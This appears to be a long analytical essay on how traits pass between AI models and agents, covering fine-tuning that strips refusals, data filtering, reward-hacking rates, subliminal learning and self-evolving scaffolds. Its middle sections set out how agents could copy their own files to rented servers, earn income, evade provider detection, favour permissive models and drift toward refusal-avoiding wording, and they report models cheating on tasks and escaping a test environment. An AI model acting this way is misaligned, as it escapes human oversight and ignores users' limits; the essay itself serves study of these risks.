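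Models in the same family were much more alike than models paired at random, and they were generally less alike the more generations separated them. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would not produce this pattern, so changes on Hugging Face must tend to go in the same direction. Suppose that two children each differ from their parent in 10 of 100 traits, and so share 90 with it. If the changes are random, the siblings share about 81 traits with each other. If 8 of the 10 changes are the same in both children, the siblings share 96.

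Laufer and colleagues then looked at which way individual traits drift:

- **Licences** changed in 15% of inheritances, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones or to copyleft, which requires derivatives to stay open. The conference abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* adds that this often violates the parent's licence.
- **Languages** became fewer, with a strong drift towards English alone.
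- **Tasks** changed in 23% of inheritances, typically from general language processing towards specialised jobs such as classification.
- **Model cards** shrank to about half the length of the parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated.

The researchers suggest that market demand and the habits of open-source developers drive these changes. Software may also explain part of the pattern, because models fine-tuned with the same tool will have similar metadata if the tool fills it in, even if the models behave differently. The trees also depend on uploaders naming the parent model, so they omit unrecorded links.

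These measurements do not cover model behaviour. Changing a model's licence from Google's Gemma licence to the MIT licence does not change what it refuses, and a model that has lost its refusals may have the same metadata as its parent. Two of the trends are still indirectly relevant to safety. Gemma's licence forbids certain uses, such as generating pornography, and the MIT licence does not, so a model can lose this legal restriction but keep its trained refusals. Shorter model cards also make it harder for adopters to find out what somebody did to a model's safety training.

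### What fine-tuning does to refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that training on as few as ten harmful examples could make an aligned model comply with more than 90% of the harmful requests in a test. The model kept its general abilities, according to *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026). Harmless training data could also weaken refusals, which matters more for heredity because far more people want a model that is good at their job than one that helps with crimes.

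*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers an explanation of why training on an unrelated task, such as mathematics, can damage a model's safeguards. A model's weights can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Moving the point in certain directions reduces safety, while moving it at right angles to those directions does not. Training for an unrelated task starts out almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, so it looks safe. But as training continues, the path curves and can turn towards them. A check on the first few training steps could therefore miss the damage.

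The size of the loss is hard to predict. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 checkpoints made from two base models and two datasets. Harmfulness scores varied with the base model, the data and the length of training. They varied even when only the random seed changed, the number that determines things like the order of the training examples. Two people can therefore follow the same procedure and produce one model that is much safer than the other. A single figure for transmission loss, like the 10% in the earlier example, is an average over very different outcomes.

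Base models also differ in how safe they are before fine-tuning. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared 264 fine-tuned models with their four base models. The Llama and Gemma base models scored 100 for safety on questions about illegal activity, Qwen 93 and Mistral 53. Some modifications also break a model, and ten of the 264 fine-tuned models failed to produce valid output.

Some developers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps (weight updates) of hostile fine-tuning. Another approach is to repair the model after fine-tuning, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that does this without further training. If sharing sites or popular tools applied such patches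 by default, they could offset some of the loss of safeguards, but users could still leave the patches out.

### Knowledge that a model never had

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. One filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version passed such documents to a small AI classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

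The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On a biology test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they scored close to chance when they had to judge each answer separately. Their ignorance withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards did. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topics.

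Many different mutations can disrupt a learned refusal, but a model trained on filtered data can become dangerous only by gaining specific knowledge, which random changes and unrelated training are very unlikely to supply. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a downstream user can't reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Filtering may also work beyond language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at viral proteins, with a larger drop in the larger models, but no worse at other proteins.

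However, a filtered model may still try to help with an attack when asked, and fail only because it doesn't know how. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. They point to earlier models trained on text without toxic content, which were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, possibly because a model has to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is more optimistic that careful choice of training data could shape a model's tendencies as well as its knowledge.

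Agents weaken the protection further because they can look up information. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage used together.

The cost of retraining a filtered model offers limited protection because only one person has to pay it. The hostile fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Good data may cost more, as O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. Once somebody publishes a retrained model, everyone else can copy its weights exactly and for free. Resistance to tampering therefore delays the first dangerous variant but doesn't limit how far it spreads.

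### How much models differ in cheating

An inherited disposition matters for selection only if base models differ in it. Cheating on tasks is a useful example because an agent that cheats ignores limits its user has set. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures, among other things, how often agents exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI were among the worst, with rates in double figures according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. But Gemini 3.8 Flash is a closed model, as is xAI's Grok 4.7, which reached 50.9%, so keeping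 weights private doesn't by itself prevent cheating.

Other tests give different cheating rates. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 11%, DeepSeek at 75% and Grok at 78%, as reported in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gray Swan's tracker put Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. An earlier set of tests, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses an AI monitor to detect cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. The percentages are therefore best used to compare models within a single test, where the differences are large.

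Gray Swan attributes much of the habit to training, where a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work. If that is right, the habit is in the weights, and unmodified copies inherit all of it. The tracker compares developers' own releases, so it measures how much potential parent models vary, but not how much of that variation their fine-tuned descendants inherit. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, told reporters that people who host an open-weight model themselves want reasonable alignment "built in" by default.

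### Safety as a passenger

In genetics, a gene hitchhikes when it spreads because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome. Something similar should happen with model weights. Adopters choose a base model for its ability, size or convenience, and its safety dispositions are copied with it because they are in the same file. The dispositions can therefore spread without any fitness advantage of their own. Later modification can separate them from the abilities that adopters wanted.

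A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the base model. Suppose that 70% of the copies in use descend from a careful base and 30% from a careless one. Half of the copies from each base are fine-tuned, and fine-tuning removes the careful disposition from 40% of the careful base's fine-tuned descendants. The share of all copies that are careful is then 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 56%. Preventing every loss during fine-tuning would raise it to 70%. But if the careless base became slightly better at programming and the two bases exchanged shares, the careful share would fall from 56% to 24% without any change in people's views on safety.

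Losses also compound down a lineage. If 40% is lost at each step, 60% of children, 36% of grandchildren and 22% of great-grandchildren remain careful. Many model families on Hugging Face are broad and shallow, and new base models keep displacing old ones, which limits this decay. The safety training of the next popular base model therefore probably matters more than what remains of the last one's after ten rounds of fine-tuning. Because downloads are concentrated on a few families, a handful of developers largely decide what that training is.

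Undesirable behaviors can spread in the same way. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 retained adopters better than most rivals, and Moonshot is among the developers whose models had double-digit cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests. Adopters who chose such a model for its programming ability would have spread its tendency to cheat unintentionally.

The prediction would be wrong if, among models fine-tuned for harmless purposes, descendants of careful base models were no more careful than descendants of careless ones. Testing this would require Laufer and colleagues' family trees and behavioural tests of both parent models and their offspring.

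### Traits that pass through data

A popular model can also influence models that are not descended from it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher's outputs that seem unrelated to it. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) notes that the same procedure can transfer misalignment and unsafe behaviour, so removing suspicious text from the data is not a sufficient defence.

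Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by shared ancestry. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of training on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. On this account, subliminal learning occurs only between closely related models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, whose makers had varied the starting weights and training data. They counted how many students were more likely to name the target animal than any of the comparison students, whose teachers had no such preference.

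| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| A Pythia and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared ancestry greatly helps traits pass through number lists, but it isn't strictly necessary. It seems to matter less in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. There, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared a base model with their teacher had no consistent advantage. Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation, so traits may cross between model families more often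 than the experiments with numbers suggest.

The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen model trained with its default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but only 12.9% under an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. An OpenClaw agent, which runs under a 33,000-character prompt, might therefore show little of a trait its model picked up under a one-line prompt.

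Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with larger models that had already learned to follow instructions, which may explain the disagreement, though it remains unsettled. Most of the evidence on both sides concerns favourite animals. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied misalignment directly and found that the teacher determines the direction of the change while the data determine its size. If this also holds for good dispositions, a careful teacher could make its students more careful through data unrelated to safety.

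### Patterns within the weights

A trait can pass from a teacher model to a student model without anyone copying the weights file, so the unit of inheritance may be smaller than the file. On this view, the replicator is a pattern within the weights, and the file only carries it, much as a chromosome carries genes.

Several findings support this view. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the transfer of a trait to the student model learning a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity that pushes its behaviour one way. Nief and colleagues found that a single direction accounted for most of the effect in adapters of rank below 64.

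Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (*Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, 2026) isolated such a direction without knowing the trait in advance. They had one teacher generate data for several unrelated tasks, fine-tuned the same base model separately on each dataset and compared the resulting weight changes. Useful skills change the weights by different amounts from task to task, while the teacher's trait changes them by nearly the same amount every time. The method therefore divides the average change in each direction by its variance.

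Suppose a skill shifts the weights by 5 units on average with a variance of 9, and a trait shifts them by 2 units with a variance of 0.01. The average alone points mostly to the skill, but dividing each average by its variance gives the skill a score of about 0.6 and the trait a score of 200. Exaggerating the isolated direction reveals what the trait is, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Egan and colleagues did this with animal preferences in a Qwen model, with almost no loss of the model's other abilities. But the method always returns some direction, so a person still has to check whether it represents a disposition or a skill.

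These experiments show that a trait can be small, separable and transferable. To be a unit of selection, a pattern must also leave more or fewer copies because of its own effects, independently of the rest of the file. It can't do so in a plain download, because everything in the file is copied together. Adapters come closest, since people share them as separate files and can choose one over another. An adapter's effect still depends on its base model, just as a gene's effect depends on other genes.

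In *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures*, Kumaresan (2026) tried to evolve a population of adapters directly. Sixteen adapters shared a base model of about 150 million parameters, and a router chose four of them for each piece of text. The worst adapters died and mutated copies of the best replaced them, while part of each dying adapter's weights went to a neighbour. The complete system predicted text slightly better than a version without evolution, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Kumaresan separated the components' effects, a redesigned router accounted for the whole improvement, and the cycle of death, inheritance and mutation made prediction about 3% worse.

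The experiment used one small model with three runs per condition, and the estimated harm was barely statistically significant. It measured how well the system predicted text, not whether any pattern spread, so it doesn't refute the view that patterns are units of selection. But it does suggest that random mutation and selection add little where ordinary training already improves the adapters. On sharing sites, too, most new variants come from people who train models for a purpose.

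The unit to follow therefore depends on how people copy models. When they download or quantise a model, the unit is the whole file, and the model's safety properties and abilities are copied together. When they merge models, exchange adapters or distil one model into another, a pattern can spread without its original file, and a family tree based on weights will show only part of the pattern's descent.

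## Prompts, identity files and notes as the inherited unit

A pattern can spread through data without its weights file, and text can do so much more easily. In March 2026 an AI safety essayist used the name "personality self-replicators" for agents that would copy only the text that defines them, not the model. Black and colleagues had already considered this case in their 2025 work on RepliBench, as an agent that accesses its model only through an API.

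### How a few text files could spread

The argument starts from the small size of the files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another, which total about 50 kilobytes. An agent with a long history and task list might have a megabyte, which a slow home connection uploads in about a second. The weights of a large model take up about a million times as much.

The copy can get everything else it needs at its destination. OpenClaw's code is public, and by March 2026 people had forked its GitHub repository about 51,000 times. The copy can rent a model from a company, as its parent did, or download an open one.

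The parent therefore has to sign up with a hosting service, start another server, copy its files there and run a command to install OpenClaw. The essayist thinks models from early 2026 can easily do all of this. Some hosts have free tiers, and some owners have given their agents a credit card number or left a browser logged in to a payment account. Eventually the agent needs an income. Agents had already tried gig work, prediction markets, job applications and launching tokens. Many of these attempts failed, and successes are hard to verify because some of the people reporting them also sell guides to making money with OpenClaw.

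A lineage could begin without any agent wanting to escape. An owner might ask for it, a prompt might have an unintended effect, or an ordinary agent might do something unlikely. Unlike the spiral personas, such agents would not need users to repost them, though some people might help for money or out of conviction.

Agents could then evolve by Lewontin's conditions, since they edit their own files, some would spread more than others, and their copies would inherit the edits. The essayist points out that these agents also solve problems, so an agent could work out which change would help and give it to its copy. A random change to a program often breaks it, but an agent usually still works after a few sentences in its persona are rewritten. An agent can also combine passages from two personas.

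The essayist expects damage similar to that from computer viruses, mainly scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power. Such damage can persist. In 2021 police forces from eight countries seized servers belonging to the Emotet malware network and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year.

### Money, passive models and gatekeepers

*The Next Ecology*, an essay on self-replicating software, argues that models can already do various online jobs and that one could plausibly earn its own subscription fee each month. One reader, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, found that it needed an expensive frontier model to be effective and doubted that an agent could pay for one by running cryptocurrency scams. An agent can cut its costs by changing models. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst redirected requests from Anthropic's models to Kimi 2.5 and paid about a twentieth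 as much. At that ratio, an agent that had to earn $300 a month would need only $15, although it might also earn less with a weaker model.

The same reader found the agent passive. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals so that it can work in the background, but this one asked permission before doing almost anything. The reader concluded that even an owner who wanted a self-perpetuating agent could not get one from a commercial frontier model, because the model did not tend to behave that way. If so, the obstacle depends on the model, and the agent can switch to another model. The reader expected the obstacle to weaken in six to nine months, when open models would match the commercial ones of early 2026. GLM-5.2, an open model, has since completed a full replication cycle in simplified tests, though only when told to.

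Registration is a harder problem. Another reader reported that almost every agent they had used failed CAPTCHAs, and so would struggle to open hosting accounts or obtain API keys. A project called Moltbunker advertises a network where agents could start copies without anyone's approval, but it has no working demonstration, and the essayist suspects a cryptocurrency scam. But a human accomplice could open accounts for many agents, and an agent may already be able to use its owner's accounts. The reader's stronger point is that agents will probably fail at these steps many times before they succeed, which gives defenders a chance to study them.

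Companies that rent out models can cut off an agent's access. In March the essayist considered this a major reason to expect little harm from a first wave, since few companies sold models good enough for long tasks. But these companies first have to find the agent among the tens of trillions of tokens they process a day, and a replicator's requests may look like those of any other web application. Defenders who can't read an agent's files have to rely on behaviour such as opening new servers, using throwaway email addresses and copying files out, which some legitimate software also does. Cryptocurrency payments help investigators because they leave a public trail.

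Cost and registration slow down every agent that has to rent a server. Passive models and vigilant providers stop only the agents that depend on them, and a capable open model removes that dependence.

### Personality or scaffolded system

Some readers objected to the name. One preferred "scaffolded system", meaning the code, memory, prompts and persona together, because "personality" sounds too much like the characters that arise from a prompt and a particular set of weights. Another reader noted that Claude, which is such a character, stays within a fairly narrow range whatever prompt it receives. The essayist replied that a scaffolded system includes the model, but the argument is that the agent need not copy the model or most of the scaffold.

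Much of this disagreement is about words, but some of it has practical consequences. A useful test is whether a copy gets a change from its parent. If an agent adds a line to SOUL.md and copies the file, its copy has the line. If it alters OpenClaw's code but the copy installs the public version, the copy lacks the alteration. If a company retrains the model that both agents rent, parent and copy change on the same day, though neither inherited the change from the other. By this test, the essayist is right about an agent that copies only its text, but an agent that also copies its altered code passes on that code as well as a personality.

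The test also shows that text carries only part of a character. Identical identity files could produce a bold agent on one model and a hesitant one on another. The copy inherits something closer to a set of instructions for making a character, and the model determines much of the result.

### Inheriting what a parent has learned

An agent can pass on what it has learned, without any change to its weights, by writing notes and including them when it copies itself. This is a form of the inheritance that the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed for animals, in which offspring receive characteristics their parents acquired during their lives. Biologists rejected his idea as a general account of heredity, since a blacksmith's children, for example, are not born with strong arms.

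Zhou and Freeman tested this in their work on cheap devices. According to Digital Trends, copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, read notes left by their predecessors, and their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Reading a note does not change a model's weights, so a checksum of the weights file would be the same for first-generation and fifth-generation agents.

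A note with the password of one test device helps only on that device, but a note that explains how to get a model running on an unfamiliar processor could help on thousands of machines. Either kind could raise the success rate in a repeated test. Some of that gain might come from selection instead of learning, if successful agents are more likely to leave notes or later agents keep only the useful ones.

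An agent can pass on caution in this way as well as skill. After an angry complaint, it might write a reminder to ask before deleting anything. It might also write that a certain model refuses a request unless the agent rewords it. Some lines would be hard to classify. "Send no more than ten messages an hour" might reflect consideration for other people or a lesson about spam filters. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes work on "mis-evolution", in which agents become riskier as they expand their own memory and tools.

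### Lo and Zhao's three kinds of adaptation

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how fast a population adjusts to a changed environment under three forms of inheritance. It builds on Brennan and colleagues' model and keeps that model's strong assumptions, so a lineage again grows fastest when the share f of its members taking an action equals the frequency p with which that action succeeds.

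Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by departing from this share its growth regret. Close to the best share, it is approximately

R ≈ (f − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

Halving the error therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter. They measure speed by how many generations a population needs to bring the loss below a chosen level, and by the long-run rate at which the loss shrinks.

Under Darwinian evolution, each member's behaviour is fixed at birth, and the population adapts only because better-suited lineages outgrow the others. Suppose an action succeeds 80% of the time. One member in a thousand belongs to a lineage that takes it 80% of the time, while the rest take it half the time. The population will typically need about 50 generations for the average to reach 78%, or about 86 if the better lineage starts at one in a million. If there is no such lineage and no mutation, the average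 will never reach 78%.

Under Lamarckian evolution, members also learn and pass on what they have learned, as copies do when they read their predecessors' notes. If learning halves the remaining error in each generation, members that start at 50% reach 78% in four generations, and none of them has to begin with the right behaviour.

Agent-directed evolution adds a search, in which an agent produces several variants of itself, tests them, keeps the best for further learning, and decides how many to try. An agent would be doing this if it drafted ten versions of its SOUL.md and gave its copy the one that worked best.

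Lo and Zhao prove that agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution the slowest, provided that learning is effective enough. This condition matters for notes because a copy inherits its parent's mistakes as readily as its discoveries. Trying more variants always speeds up adaptation. On the easiest problems, trying n variants adds about 2 log n to the rate at which the loss shrinks, so ten variants reduce the loss by a further factor of about 100 in each generation. On harder problems, the benefit levels off. If trying variants uses resources, an agent should try more of them when its learning is poor, the problem is easy or each trial uses few resources.

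### Fast progress towards the wrong target

All this assumes the agent judges its variants by the right standard. Suppose the best share is still 80%, but 95% scores highest on the agent's own test. The table compares a lineage that halves its distance to this wrong target each generation with one that has the correct target.

| Generation | Share with correct target | Loss | Share with wrong target | Loss |
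|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.193 | 50% | 0.193 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.054 | 72.5% | 0.015 |
| 2 | 72.5% | 0.015 | 83.8% | 0.005 |
| 3 | 76.3% | 0.004 | 89.4% | 0.038 |
| 4 | 78.1% | 0.001 | 92.2% | 0.075 |
| Eventually | 80% | 0 | 95% | 0.140 |

For two generations the lineage with the wrong target does better, because its target lies in the same direction as the right one but further away, so a short trial would have favoured it. It then passes the best share and gets steadily worse, while its score on its own test improves in every generation. Lo and Zhao prove that, in general, the loss does not vanish when the target is wrong, and that trying more variants only brings the agent to the wrong target sooner.

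They add that natural selection can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on what actually happens rather than on the agent's test scores. This is only limited reassurance, because their model defines the right behaviour as whatever makes a lineage grow. When people decide which agents to copy, selection favours the behaviour those people reward. But if agents copy themselves unsupervised, selection favours whatever spreads, and an agent whose notes gave too much weight to its owner's approval would be the one with the mistaken target.

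### Notes that pass between unrelated agents

Text can also pass between agents that are not parent and copy. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. Digital Trends reported that the agents left notes for one another during the incident.

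Agents can also exchange text in public. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) describes Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network where AI agents talk to one another. Its posts are poor evidence of what agents pass on unprompted, because people wrote or directed an unknown share of them. The essayist also thought the site had lost nearly all its momentum by March. But any agent that reads such a site and can edit its own files could add a stranger's advice to its instructions.

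Sideways transfer weakens the link between what is good for a passage of text and what is good for the agent that has it. Suppose that agents without a certain passage leave 1.2 copies each per round, while agents with it leave only 0.9, perhaps because it makes them waste money on posting. If the passage could travel only from parent to copy, it would eventually disappear. But if each agent with the passage also persuades one other agent to adopt it every two rounds, the number with the passage grows by 40% a round at first, twice as fast as the number without it. Once nearly every agent has the passage, few are left to persuade, and the whole population shrinks by about 10% a round.

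Family trees become less informative for the same reason. An investigator who found a dangerous instruction in one agent could not assume that the agent's parent had it too, or that the agent's copies were the main place to look for it. Message logs might be more useful than a record of which agent started which.

### The model as part of the environment

People who copy a model's weights copy its safety training along with the abilities they want. When an agent copies only text, the copy does not include that training. The model is then part of the environment in which the text succeeds or fails, and its safety training still restrains the agent.

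Suppose a cautious text leaves 1.2 copies per round on any model, while a pushier text leaves 1.8 on a permissive model and none on a strict one, which refuses to act on it. If each copy ends up on a random model, the pushier text grows faster than the cautious one only when more than two thirds of the models are permissive. If copies stay on their parent's model, the pushier text grows faster on permissive models, however few there are at first, and becomes more common overall unless those models reach capacity. A line in the notes recording which model did not refuse could be enough to keep copies on that model.

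Selection should therefore favour text that works on permissive models. Garcia and colleagues counted thousands of open models, enough to guarantee a supply of permissive ones, and a company can add restrictions only to the models it rents out.

Text can also adapt to a strict model instead of moving to another one. Researchers have used variation and selection to improve prompts in systems such as Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, and The Brighter Side of News reports that they have used evolutionary methods to search for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. An uncontrolled lineage could arrive at such wording without anyone searching for it, because a copy whose notes happened to avoid refusals would leave more copies than one whose notes provoked them.

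Text that runs on strict models may still spread faster, despite the refusals, if those models are much better at earning money and solving problems. The prediction is therefore weaker the further permissive models lag behind. The prediction would be wrong if lineages of text stayed on strict models even when equally capable permissive ones were available at the same price.

### When a written safety rule would last

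Even a rule that the model reads and follows can disappear when agents edit their files. Computers copy text as exactly as weights, but agents rewrite their files, shorten them to save space and drop lines that seem to get in the way. If a rule doesn't affect how many copies an agent leaves, and 5% of copies lose it in each generation, about 36% of agents still have it after 20 generations.

A rule that helps an agent spread can hold out against such losses, though not in every agent. Suppose that agents with the rule leave 1.2 copies each and agents without it leave 1.0, with the same 5% loss. The share with the rule settles at 70%. In general, a rule persists if the advantage it gives outweighs the loss, that is, if

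w₁ × (1 − u) > w₀

where w₁ is the number of copies left by an agent with the rule, w₀ the number left by an agent without it, and u the fraction of copies that lose it.

Which rules get passed on depends on who or what selects the agents. Owners who copy the agents they trust will spread a rule against deleting files without permission. Agents that copy themselves may keep a rule against annoying strangers, because complaints get agents removed. An agent that follows a rule against copying itself without approval can pass that rule on only through copies that people make or approve, so an unsupervised lineage would have to begin with an agent that lacked the rule or ignored it.

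Outsiders can give agents a reason to keep their safety rules. The essayist suggests that trusted organisations could give defensive agents a signed credential that expires after a fixed time, so that model providers would know not to shut them down. If the signature also covered the text of an agent's safety rules, an agent that deleted them would lose its credential and its access to providers that required one. The rules would then persist wherever agents gained more from that access than they could from breaking the rules.

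A company that hosts agents for its customers has the simpler option of inserting the same safety rules into every prompt from outside the agent's own files. These rules do not have to survive copying, because each new agent on that host receives them, but an agent that copies its files to another host leaves them behind.

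## The scaffold as the inherited unit

Safeguards in an agent's own program can move with the agent, unlike rules that a host adds to prompts. A scaffold is ordinary code, so a computer copies it as exactly as it copies weights. It is also much easier to edit than weights, because a language model can read the code and rewrite one function without touching the rest. Several research groups have evolved scaffolds this way while keeping the model fixed.

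### One cycle of evolution

Much of this work follows the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an AI builds new coding agents and researchers choose the tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights nobody changed, and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each cycle had four steps:

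1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent's test logs go to a model, which proposes one improvement, and the parent edits a copy of its own code to add it.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. If not, the software discards it.

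After 80 cycles, the best agent fixed 50% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included a tool that replaces single passages instead of whole files and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best.

Many edits seriously damaged the agents. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of new agents could still edit code. Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped, because the best agent's lineage included two drops in score. A version of the system that always built on the current best agent reached only 39.7%.

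The evolved code also worked with other models. On SWE-bench, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini added only about one percentage point to the score of each of two Claude models. An exact copy of a scaffold can therefore be much fitter with one model than with another.

Later systems vary the cycle. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides evolution by scoring whole clades (each an agent and its descendants), and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

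### Lucky scores and DarwinX

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so the highest scorer may only be lucky. If twenty new agents each have a 40% chance of solving any task, the best of them will typically score about 52% on a test of 60 tasks and about 46% on a test of 200. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore tested in stages. On SWE-bench, every new agent got 10 tasks, those that could still edit code got 50 more, and only the strongest went on to 200.

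Noise also hides small drops in performance. If an approval step lowers an agent's success rate from 40% to 39%, an identical agent without the step will win only about 55% of 60-task comparisons, leaving out ties, so selection against the step is weak. With more accurate tests, selection would remove the step faster, unless the tests also gave credit for asking for approval.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, deal with noise by repeating tests. Their system, built at Salesforce, evolves prompts and written skills as well as code, so its results concern more than the program alone. For each task, it compares the share of runs that the child solves with the share that its parent solves. The net gain g is the sum of all the differences, and the regression R is the sum of the losses alone. A child is eligible for promotion if

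g > 0 and R ≤ δ

where δ is a small tolerance. On most of the benchmarks, three runs per task are enough for a first screening, but a child can shape later rounds only after further tests, usually five runs per task. The system can also merge variants that solve different tasks, and it keeps the result only if it solves everything its parents did.

| Benchmark | Tasks used for evolution | Tasks used for the final score | Before | After |
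|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 89 | The same 89 | 75.5% | 83.2% |
| TerminalWorld (command-line work) | 94 | 41 others | 61.0% | 68.3% |
| WebArena-Infinity (web applications) | 300 synthetic requests | 1,260 others | 43.5% | 93.0% |

Each row used the same model before and after. The scaffold from Terminal-Bench also solved 84.2% of SWE-bench Verified without further evolution, compared with 80.8% for a reference scaffold.

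The TerminalWorld result is the weakest. The evolved scaffold scored 100% on the tasks used for screening but 68.3% on new tasks, so much of the apparent progress did not carry over. The gain on new tasks was three tasks out of 41, which could easily be chance, and a scaffold that had not evolved on TerminalWorld did equally well. The WebArena-Infinity gain is far too large to be chance.

### Separating the scaffold from the weights

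Hebbar and colleagues tested SIA on two tasks besides Chinese criminal charges. On each task, SIA revised the scaffold until progress stalled and then trained the weights. The scores from each stage show roughly how much of the improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the weights. Higher is better in every row.

| Task | Start | After scaffold changes | After weight training as well | Scaffold's share of the gain |
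|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the criminal charge | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 64% |
| Writing a fast program for a graphics processor | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1% |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 80% |

These shares depend on the order of the stages. No run trained the weights alone, so the scaffold's share includes any improvement that training the weights could also have produced.

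Traits can also move between the weights and the scaffold. In the gene-activity task, the trained model added two lines of code that round its estimates to whole, non-negative numbers, which no scaffold revision had done. Anyone could copy those two lines into another scaffold without the weights.

### How safety changed as agents evolved

The same before-and-after comparison can also measure changes in safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let agents improve themselves at ordinary work, then measured how the agents handled harmful requests and risky situations. The weights stayed fixed in the three experiments below.

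| What changed | How it changed | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|
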